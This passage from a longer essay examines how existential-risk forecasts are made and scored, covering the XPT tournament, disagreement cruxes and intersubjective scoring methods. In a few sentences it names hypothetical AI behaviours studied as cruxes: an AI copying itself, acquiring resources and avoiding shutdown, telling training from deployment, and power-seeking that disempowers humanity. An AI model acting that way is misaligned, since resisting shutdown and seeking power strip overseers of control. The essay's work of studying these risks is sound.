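Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, investigated the reasons behind people's estimates. In 2024 they ran three workshops on imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each beginning with 25 deaths. Thirty-six participants, including nuclear experts and skilled forecasters, estimated the chance of escalation through a series of steps: 100 further deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear attack on a US state. They could also let the conflict skip steps.

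For one of the China scenarios, the participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the final step differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Multiplication explains part of this, since lowering the chance of each of the five steps from 10% to 1% makes the final probability 100,000 times smaller. But the participants also disagreed about the route. Of the sixteen possible routes to an attack on a US state, the average participant gave a 70–75% chance to the one they thought most likely, and in every scenario the group picked at least five different routes as most likely.

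Kwong and colleagues conclude that the enormous spread in the estimates comes mainly from disagreement about how wars escalate, and that forecasting only made this disagreement visible. This is persuasive for many of the estimates, but some participants were far too confident. In one scenario, a participant was 99.999% sure that an attack on a US state would come without any of the intermediate steps, while another was certain that it would come only after all of them. Both participants may have reported what they believed, but at least one of them was badly wrong.

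Forecasts about AI also suggest that the forecasters have different models, and much of their disagreement seems to be about when AI will become powerful and how soon any disaster would follow. The XPT's AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2030 a probability 200 times as high as the superforecasters did. The ratio fell to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, defining it as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. Under that assumption, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 7% and 3%, only 1.3 bits apart.

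People who agree on how dangerous AI is in each of LEAP's two scenarios can still give different overall estimates if they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Suppose two people both accept the panel's medians of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and ignore anything in between. The one who gives rapid progress a 20% chance gets an overall estimate of 3.6%, while the one who gives it an 80% chance gets 8.4%.

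Other findings are easier to explain as noise. XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks. They may have a model of the world in which civilisation is fragile, or they may just use bigger numbers than other people for anything frightening. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest. The eight probably did not all have models good enough to support such different numbers.

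If a disagreement between 3% and 0.3% survives months of argument and shrinks when people assume the same thing about AI, it is probably more than noise. No comparable evidence supports distinguishing 3% from 3.3%. But knowing that two people have different models doesn't tell us which model is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that accuracy on the XPT questions that have since resolved did not correlate with people's long-run estimates.

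## Can questions that resolve soon show whose long-run estimate to trust?

The XPT included questions about the near future as well as about extinction, partly to find out whether the most accurate short-range forecasters agreed with the experts or with the superforecasters on long-run risk. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

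### Three years of results

Experts and superforecasters did about equally well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

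Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but were no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

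A short track record is not enough to earn trust about extinction. Otherwise we would have to take seriously the no-change rule, which puts the chance of extinction at 0%. That rule would almost certainly have done just as well between 2022 and 2025 whether the chance of extinction by 2100 was 20% or 0.1%. The same is true of a person who did well mainly by expecting little to change.

Both groups of participants underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The benchmarks are MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

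| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts did better on all four, but they did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so their better results on AI may partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own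 field.

The institute also divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their views on risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader who listened only to the most accurate quarter would have little reason to change their estimate of any long-run risk.

Thirty-eight questions are few for identifying skilled forecasters, though. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of people and ask at least a hundred questions that resolve within six to nine months. With fewer questions, luck affects each person's score more, which pulls any correlation with that score towards zero. If skill accounted for half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.20 between skill and risk estimates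 would appear as 0.14. The XPT result is therefore better evidence against a strong link than against a weak one.

### What the Olympiad result is worth

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who trusted both groups equally beforehand would therefore shift their weights on that subject from 50:50 to 79:21. This is 1.9 bits of evidence, which is a lot for one question. But the experts still thought the result unlikely, and a forecaster who had said 50% would have given it more than 3.7 times the probability that the experts did.

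The XPT medians for extinction caused by AI were 3% and 0.38%, so the same person would start with an estimate of 1.7% if they weighted the two equally. If trust carried over completely from the Olympiad to extinction, the new weights would raise that estimate to 2.4%. If the person thought there was only a one-in-five chance that it carried over at all, their estimate would rise to 1.8%.

Multiplying the four ratios in the table gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would move the reader's estimate almost to 3% if trust carried over completely. But the four outcomes aren't independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. Someone who was wrong about that would probably have been wrong about all four.

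The surprise could also change people's estimates directly, by changing what they think about AI rather than whom they trust. A superforecaster who put extinction at 0.38% because they expected slow progress now has a reason to raise that number, but one who expected rapid progress and thought killing everybody would be very hard has learned almost nothing relevant.

### Does skill last for decades?

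Good forecasters of elections and benchmarks can use past elections and earlier benchmark scores. They have no comparable cases for extinction, so the habits that made them accurate may not help. There is little evidence from forecasts over ten years or more to settle this. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded much research on forecasting, reviewed past long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to check and few came with a stated degree of confidence. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reviews the available studies and finds surprisingly few that compare experts with skilled generalists, even over short periods. In the best of these studies, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly.

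One small study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), does include forecasts that look 25 years ahead. It scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which countries would lose territory to secession or have their borders redrawn. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance.

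Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast better than non-specialists over 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country did go nuclear and 9% to the rest, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists' Brier score was 0.05 and the non-specialists' was 0.08, where lower is better. Giving every case the same probability, set to the actual rate at which countries went nuclear, would have scored 0.10. On borders, specialists and non-specialists both scored 0.15, only a little better than the 0.17 from using the actual rate in the same way. So knowledge of a subject can improve forecasts decades ahead, but we can't assume that it will in any given field.

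The nuclear result depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The significance test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and period as separate observations, but they cover just 23 countries and groups, so they provide weaker evidence than 126 independent observations would.

The study also provides no evidence about small probabilities or second digits, because forecasters could choose only multiples of ten percent. The researchers told them to round down to zero if a probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all forecasts were zero. At 25 years, this scale would have turned both the XPT experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% into zero.

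The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table shows the average answers.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one did so before 2022, so the specialists scored better on the first two periods. The groups agree almost exactly on the last two, and Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who was more skilled can't reduce our uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047 or 2097. The same problem arose later in the XPT, where more and less accurate participants also had similar long-run views.

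The specialists' better scores on nuclear war also depend on no war having broken out between 1997 and 2007. If one had, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Forecasters who give a catastrophe a low probability score well as long as it doesn't happen, whether or not they are skilled.

Forecasters can make one useful check without waiting. If the risk is f in each period and stays constant, the chance of at least one event in T periods is

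1 − (1 − f)^T.

A risk of 1% per year therefore becomes 63.4% over a century. People tend to underestimate how quickly risks accumulate, and some give nearly the same answer for 25 years as for five. The proliferation specialists' forecasts were closer to the formula than other people's, and also more accurate. An existential risk forecaster who gives 10% for the next 25 years and 12% for the next 75 should be able to explain why most of the danger comes early. Matching the formula is only weak evidence of accuracy, since a forecaster can apply it perfectly to a yearly risk that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

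### Questions whose answers would change the estimate

A near-term question can be useful without identifying the best forecaster, if its answer would change what people believe about the long run. *Improving judgments of existential risk* warns that such questions are hard to find. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* how the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical groups, whose estimates ended up 7.7 bits apart, spent April and May 2023 looking for them.

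Eleven participants were sceptical about AI risk, including nine superforecasters, and eleven were specialists concerned about it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them gave the growing political response to AI as their reason, so debate explains only part of this small convergence.

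Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each side listed much the same arguments for the other side's view as the other side did.

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 *cruxes*, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent longer on four. For each, they gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, using the law of total probability, which Ord and colleagues also use to allow for flawed arguments. Under this law, a person's overall estimate must equal the average of their estimates for the two answers, weighted by how likely they think each answer is.

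Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a participant who puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25%. The crux might be whether researchers will solve some important safety problem by 2030. The participant thinks there is a 20% chance that they will, and that the risk would then be 6.2%. That case contributes 0.20 × 0.062 = 1.24 percentage points to the total, so the other 23.76 must come from the case where the problem isn't solved. Since that case has an 80% chance, the risk if the problem isn't solved must be 23.76 / 0.80 = 29.7%.

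So the participant expects either a large fall, from 25% to 6.2%, or a smaller but more likely rise, to 29.7%, and these changes balance out when weighted by their probabilities. If they had kept the risk at 25% after "no", their estimates would have been inconsistent, because they would imply an overall risk of 21.2% rather than 25%.

The project measured a crux by how much its answer would change a person's belief on average, compared with the change from an oracle's answer about whether the catastrophe would happen. In this example, the crux's answer would improve the participant's expected logarithmic score by 0.029 and the oracle's answer would improve it by 0.562, so the crux is about 5% as informative as the oracle. In each group, at least half of the people had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

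A separate measure was how much a crux would narrow the gap between two people's estimates. The best question by that measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would be expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

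The measure somewhat understates changes of mind among sceptics. If a sceptic went from 0.1% to 1%, their odds would increase tenfold, but the gap would shrink by less than one percentage point. Still, the sceptics couldn't have expected many such changes. Someone at 0.1% can't, without contradiction, think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%.

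The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither group thought that near-term economic effects or most measures of AI's abilities would change its views much, even though measures such as benchmark scores are easy to check.

People can interpret the same answer differently. If someone reports that an AI resisted being shut down, a concerned participant may picture a system fighting off governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless incident that technically meets the definition. One question each group found highly informative was whether its own peers would change their minds. That is sensible if the peers would be reacting to new evidence, but it doesn't give the group an independent check on mistakes its members share.

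Much of the disagreement concerned events long after 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. A sceptic who expects the dangerous period to begin centuries from now may keep a low estimate of the risk by 2100 whatever happens by 2030.

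Most of the project's questions will resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much they should affect our trust in either side's estimate for 2100. More XPT questions will also resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

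### Breaking the estimate into steps

Forecasters use chains of conditional steps to estimate larger probabilities as well as tiny ones. The best-known example for AI is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's paper. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies the probabilities of six premises to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. A shorter version has three premises: that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are very capable and can plan strategically; that systems that would seek power in harmful ways will be much easier to build than safe ones, yet attractive enough to deploy; and that such systems, once deployed, will disempower humanity so thoroughly that it amounts to an existential catastrophe.

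The short version also gives about 5%, but Carlsmith admits to being used to thinking in terms of the six premises and doubts that the second calculation does much to guard against bias. With low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranges from about 1% to about 40%.

Such a wide range doesn't require wild disagreement about any one step. Six equal steps of 61% multiply to about 5%. Lowering each to 46% gives about 1%, and raising each to 86% gives about 40%. For a forecaster trying to decide between 12% and 14%, the demands on each step are severe:

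0.70⁶ = 11.8%

0.72⁶ = 13.9%

A difference of two percentage points on each step is enough to explain the whole gap, and few people could justify giving a premise 72% rather than 70%.

If the errors in the steps are independent, they partly cancel out. Suppose each of the six estimates is typically off by a factor of 1.2. With independent errors, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.6, which puts a 5% estimate between 3.2% and 7.8%. If the forecaster errs in the same direction every time, as a generally pessimistic or optimistic one will tend to, the factor is 1.2⁶, or about 3, and the range is 1.7% to 15%.

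The steps may also be related, so each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, which is hard to do. When two steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25% if they are unrelated but 50% if they always occur together. Someone who forgets this may calculate a total that is far too low. The total also leaves out every other route to disaster. For instance, Carlsmith's 5% doesn't cover cases where people use AI to seize power.

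The estimate also depends on which outcome is broken into steps. In *Roots of Disagreement*, sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while some concerned participants argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Six steps with a 61% chance each multiply to 5%, which is the chance of catastrophe on the sceptics' framing but the chance of survival on the other.

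Even so, estimates for the separate steps can be more informative than the total. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will survive as a state for ten years and become a nuclear power. The first gives North Korea a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of building a nuclear weapon. The second swaps the two numbers. North Korea did survive, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The two totals were equally good, but the second person had the better estimate for survival and the first had the better estimate for weapons. Multiplying those two better estimates would have given 81%.

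*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) breaks Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims, such as that AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test some of these claims on existing systems. But evidence on the early steps of the argument can show whose estimate to trust only if people disagree about those steps. In the *Roots of Disagreement* project, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires AI of that kind, then assuming such AI arrives raises the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%, and the concerned group's from 20% to 23%. Almost all of their disagreement is therefore about the later steps, which are harder to check.

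## Can a forecast be scored against other people's forecasts?

Near-term questions provide too little evidence about 2100 to show whose estimate to trust. Some researchers therefore score forecasters against each other instead of against the outcome. This *intersubjective scoring* produces results within days and lets organisers pay forecasters before any catastrophe.

### Why a market cannot price extinction

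In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. A share that pays out if humanity goes extinct by 2100 is worthless to its owner, as a bet on extinction is, because no one would be left to collect. The opposite share, which pays $1 if humanity survives, doesn't solve the problem, because wherever anyone is left to collect, it pays exactly what a safe bond worth $1 in 2100 would pay. A trader should therefore offer the same price for both, however high the risk, so we can't learn anything from the share's price that we couldn't learn from the bond's.

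The long wait is a separate problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that even doubling your money is a bad investment if it takes eighty years. The post suggests a chain of five-year markets, in which traders bet on the price in the next market and only the last market depends on the real outcome. This might work for a question such as whether America will have a larger economy than China in 2100. It would fail for extinction, because traders in the last market would pay nothing for extinction shares, and traders in each earlier market would foresee this and also pay nothing.

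### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a method that needs no outcome at all:

1. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two panels that can't communicate.
2. Members research the question and discuss it within their own panel.
3. Each member submits a forecast, and the organisers find the median of each panel.
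4. Each member earns more the closer their forecast is to the *other* panel's median.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used a version of this scoring method for its long-run questions. Forecasters scored against each other may look for an easy answer that others are likely to give, rather than the right one.

Karger and colleagues address the worry with a game in which Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, say 100 million after a quick search, or build a serious model and say 500 million. They win a large prize if all three answers match, and nothing otherwise. If all three say zero, nobody gains by switching, so this is an *equilibrium*. The same is true if all three say 100 million or all three say 500 million.

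Now suppose Anna always does the work, and Bob and Charlie know it. They can win only by doing the work too, so honest effort becomes the only equilibrium. This holds only if the prize is worth the effort and everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. Karger and colleagues add that one forecaster like Anna is enough, even among a million.

That last claim depends on the all-or-nothing prize. Under the recommended rule, which rewards closeness to the other panel's median, one diligent person has almost no influence. If eleven members of a panel say 100 million and Anna says 500 million, the median is still 100 million, and members of the other panel do best by saying 100 million as well. The recommended rule works only if people expect *most* of the other panel to be diligent, so it matters a great deal whom the organisers recruit.

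### When an honest answer loses money

Even diligent forecasters may have a reason to hide what they think. Suppose everyone on both panels starts out believing the chance of extinction is 5%. Each person then finds one independent piece of evidence, which has a 60% chance of being alarming if extinction is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who finds alarming evidence should raise their estimate to 13.6%, and someone who finds reassuring evidence should lower it to 2.6%.

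The alarmed forecaster knows that most other people have probably found reassuring evidence. Each member of the other panel has only about a 25% chance of having found something alarming. If they all report honestly, the alarmed forecaster should expect their average forecast to be 5.4%, and a reassured forecaster should expect 4.9%. If the prize depends on closeness to that average, these are the best numbers to submit:

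| Evidence found | Honest estimate | Best-paid forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Reassuring | 2.6% | 4.9% |

If forecasters then account for others doing the same, their answers move even closer to 5%. The numbers they submit reflect almost none of the evidence, even though every forecaster has understood it perfectly.

Karger and colleagues have a mathematical model in which forecasters scored against each other still do best by reporting honestly. Each forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and so reports a weighted average of their own best estimate and the forecast they expect from others. The model assumes that forecasters have no shared starting point, so every answer seems equally likely before they do any research. A forecaster's own evidence is then the best guide both to the truth and to what others will say, so an honest report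 serves both aims. This assumption usually fails for existential risk, because forecasters have seen the same earlier estimates.

The paper also discusses more practical ways the method could fail. A forecaster might expect the other panel to be biased and copy the bias. Karger and colleagues reply that this makes little sense if the other panel has an excellent record. Friends on different panels might agree on their answers in advance. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the panels anonymous and using more than two. They can also discourage laziness by requiring visible contributions to the discussion and giving prizes for good explanations.

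Someone might also ignore useful information that the other panel is unlikely to have, such as an untranslated article. Karger and colleagues recommend large panels to prevent this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, they all miss it about 60% of the time. Even when one person finds it, the median won't move unless that person persuades the others.

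The choice of formula also matters when probabilities are small. Suppose the prize depends on the squared distance between a forecast and the other panel's median, which is 1%. Someone who says 2% and someone who says one in a million both lose about 0.0001. The prize therefore gives forecasters almost no reason to consider whether a risk is 1% or ten thousand times smaller. Organisers could fix this by measuring distance in log odds.

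### Two studies of the method

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people recruited online to make ten forecasts for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned the 1,284 people in the final sample to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, measured by the Brier score. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided who won.

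The table shows the error of the median person in each group, in standard deviations from the control group's mean. Lower is better. The researchers measured errors for people's best estimates and for the full range of values they considered plausible.

| Group | People | Best estimate | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
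| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

When judged on their best estimates, people who tried to match the superforecasters were as accurate as those who tried to match reality, and both groups clearly did better than the control group. When judged on the full range, those scored with the Brier score did slightly but significantly better.

This is good evidence that people will work for an intersubjective prize. It is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring, because the study didn't use two panels that predicted each other. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann 2024, updated 2025), a review of more than 25 such methods, notes that participants may have thought the superforecasters much more accurate than themselves. If so, trying to match them was nearly the same as trying to be right. The researchers had also told participants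 that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The superforecasters were themselves competing on accuracy against real outcomes, so their forecasts were tied to the truth in a way that no panel's forecasts of extinction can be.

The other study did have two panels, each with about a dozen excellent forecasters. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021. They also estimated how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of eleven policies, such as a mask mandate, or either of two packages of policies. Nobody can check most of these estimates, because the government didn't adopt the policies then.

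The panels largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected the most from a package of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent over 40,000 deaths in 2020. Karger and colleagues found some support for the rankings in later research, which also suggested that banning large gatherings had little effect. But several later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the panels had ranked the most effective single policy.

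Agreement with published research would not be strong evidence. The Astral Codex Ten post's author once looked into the same question and relied on what seemed to be the best paper. Two panels could easily do the same and agree because they had read the same paper.

The forecasts of total deaths could be checked against what happened. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Other projections at the time were also too low for 2020, so the forecasters were hardly careless. But scoring them against each other's forecasts would have rewarded their agreement equally whether or not they were right.

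Karger and colleagues asked the forecasters afterwards whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes submitted forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven people also said they had treated their own panel's median as a guide to the other panel's, even if it was inaccurate. A 15% change would turn a 12% extinction forecast into 13.8%, enough to make the second digit unreliable as a record of what someone thinks.

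### Paying for answers that are surprisingly common

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, rewards people for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than everyone predicted. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer k receives

ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α · Σⱼ xⱼ ln(zⱼ / xⱼ).

Here xₖ is the share of people who chose k, and yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The second term rewards accurate predictions. In it, zⱼ is the share this person predicted for answer j, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count.

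Suppose the question is whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is above 5%. Everyone predicts that 20% of people will say yes, but 30% do. Each person who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.20) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and each person who said no scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The second term, with α set to 1, subtracts 0.03 from everyone's score because their predictions were inaccurate.

Honest answers can score higher under this rule because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the risk is above 5% will usually expect more people to agree than someone who doesn't. People therefore tend to expect their real opinion to be more common than the average prediction, which gives them a reason to report it. The argument requires many respondents who all start from the same beliefs and expect each other to be honest. The people who said yes scored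 0.41 because their answer was more common than predicted, and that could have happened whether the true risk was 50% or one in a million.

The method also needs a fixed list of answers, so researchers have to sort probabilities into categories. The formula doesn't account for how close the categories are to each other, which can produce odd results. Lehmann describes a study of long-term energy prices in which experts who predicted that the oil price in Australia would rise by 11–25% received high scores, as did those who predicted a rise of 51% or more, but those who predicted something in between received negative scores.

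Most experiments have not really tested the formula. Because it is hard to explain, researchers usually just tell participants that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works quite well. In one experiment, people asked about a hypothetical donation said they would give away 77% of their earnings, while people who had to pay gave away 44%. A third group, also asked hypothetically but told that honest answers would earn them more, said 47%. The message might have had the same effect with any formula, or with none. One experiment left out the message and only showed people their scores. They did become more accurate, but the task was to say whether they recognised certain names, some of them invented.

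### Using the crowd in place of the outcome

Weather services and forecasting tournaments also want to score people before events resolve. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) replaces the outcome in an ordinary scoring rule with an estimate, such as the average of everyone's forecasts. If a forecaster says q and the crowd's average is c, the Brier version of the score is (q − c)².

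Scoring a forecast against other people's forecasts can reduce the role of luck. Suppose an event has a 14% chance, one forecaster says 12%, and another says 30%. If the event happens, the worse forecaster gets the better Brier score. If the two are instead scored against a crowd average of 15%, the better forecaster gets the better score whether or not the event happens. Witkowski and colleagues tested this method on data from a large geopolitical tournament and found that it was competitive with outcome-based scores when there were few questions.

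A forecaster scored against the crowd scores best by reporting the average they expect the crowd to give. This is an honest forecast only if they think the crowd will be right on average. With existential risk, the best answer can also depend on which average the organisers choose. The five estimates averaged earlier ran from 0.1% to 80%, with a mean of 21% and a median of 5%. A forecaster who could predict those estimates would score best by reporting whichever average the organisers used, whatever they believed about extinction.

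Some recent results are encouraging. Lehmann reports a 2025 study of low-probability events in which proxy scoring made people more accurate than simply asking them, and improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. Another 2025 experiment tested a related method called peer betting. Participants guessed which of two boxes was correct, and could get a clue by doing an extra, unpaid task. Those who could bet on the correct answer did the most extra work, followed by those who bet on other people's answers, then those on a flat fee. The extra work made guesses more accurate. But a third 2025 study found that a very similar method, the Bayesian market, did no better than simply asking.

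### Markets that settle themselves

Traders can also bet on what later traders will think. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market in which people arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and earlier forecasters receive money for moving the market towards it. If the last forecast is r, someone who moved the market from q₀ to q receives

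r · ln(q/q₀) + (1−r) · ln((1−q)/(1−q₀)).

A forecaster who raises the market's estimate from 5% to 10% gains 0.036 if the last forecast is 12% and loses 0.017 if it is back at 5%.

Forecasters who arrive just before the market closes receive a flat fee, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster. For everyone else, enough people arrive later with new information that a single misleading forecast has little effect on the final one. Later forecasters also see earlier forecasts, so people have less reason to hide unusual evidence than in reciprocal scoring. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns anything because nobody has improved on the previous forecast.

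Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under five assumptions:

- Everyone is rational and indifferent to financial risk.
- Everyone starts from the same beliefs.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different probabilities.
- Given the true answer, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least somewhat informative, but no one's is close to conclusive.

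Existential risk forecasters are far from meeting these conditions. Months of debate in the XPT hardly brought people's estimates closer together, though we would expect rational people who started from the same beliefs to converge. Their evidence isn't independent either. If a popular argument makes everyone's estimate ten times too high, the last forecaster will probably believe it too, and the market will reward people for moving towards the mistake.

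Srinivasan and colleagues say that their design still needs experimental tests. Lehmann reviews two experiments with simpler versions. In one, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and a market that settled on its own closing price was as accurate as an ordinary market. But many participants failed a comprehension check and may not have noticed the difference between the two markets. In the other, with 78 people, the self-settling markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

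### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these methods reward some form of agreement, so none of them can penalise an error that everybody shares. People can also learn to agree on purpose. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, participants repeatedly played a simple game that paid them when their reports matched in certain ways. They soon settled on false reports that paid better than honest ones. Participants who received a fixed fee had no reason to lie and were more truthful. The game made it unusually easy to coordinate on false reports. Honesty also took no effort in the game, so a fixed fee may work less well for difficult forecasts.

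Published estimates make agreement even easier. A participant in a new tournament who has to predict the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk by 2100 can look up the XPT and find 1%. They could sensibly answer 1% even if they think the risk is 10%. If the new median is also 1%, it may look like confirmation even if many participants only copied the old one.

In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, the designers, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, call outcomes the gold standard and intersubjective scores a silver standard. They acknowledge that panels may agree because they share misconceptions. They also warn that reciprocal scoring fails if forecasters can rely on lazy shortcuts, and say it is critical that forecasters can't know the other panel's starting beliefs. Publishing each tournament's results makes it harder to keep those beliefs hidden in the next one.

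The designers' main proposal for checking intersubjective scoring is to ask every question in two ways. Forecasters would predict an outcome that organisers can check in a year or more, and also predict the other panel's median forecast for it. The organisers could score the second answer straight away and later find out whether people who predicted the other panel well had also predicted the outcome well. The designers want intersubjective scores to count only if they prove useful, for example by reducing random changes in people's estimates or by predicting real events.

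This is a reasonable test, but it can only cover questions that resolve. The designers say that nobody knows how quickly the link between the two kinds of accuracy weakens over longer forecast horizons. They expect intersubjective forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly, because forecasters who will be scored within days should be more careful than those who must wait twenty years. Faster scoring may plausibly increase effort, but effort helps only if people can find evidence that bears on the answer, and a panel forecasting the oil price has far more of it than one forecasting extinction.

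### Are people who understand others better forecasters?

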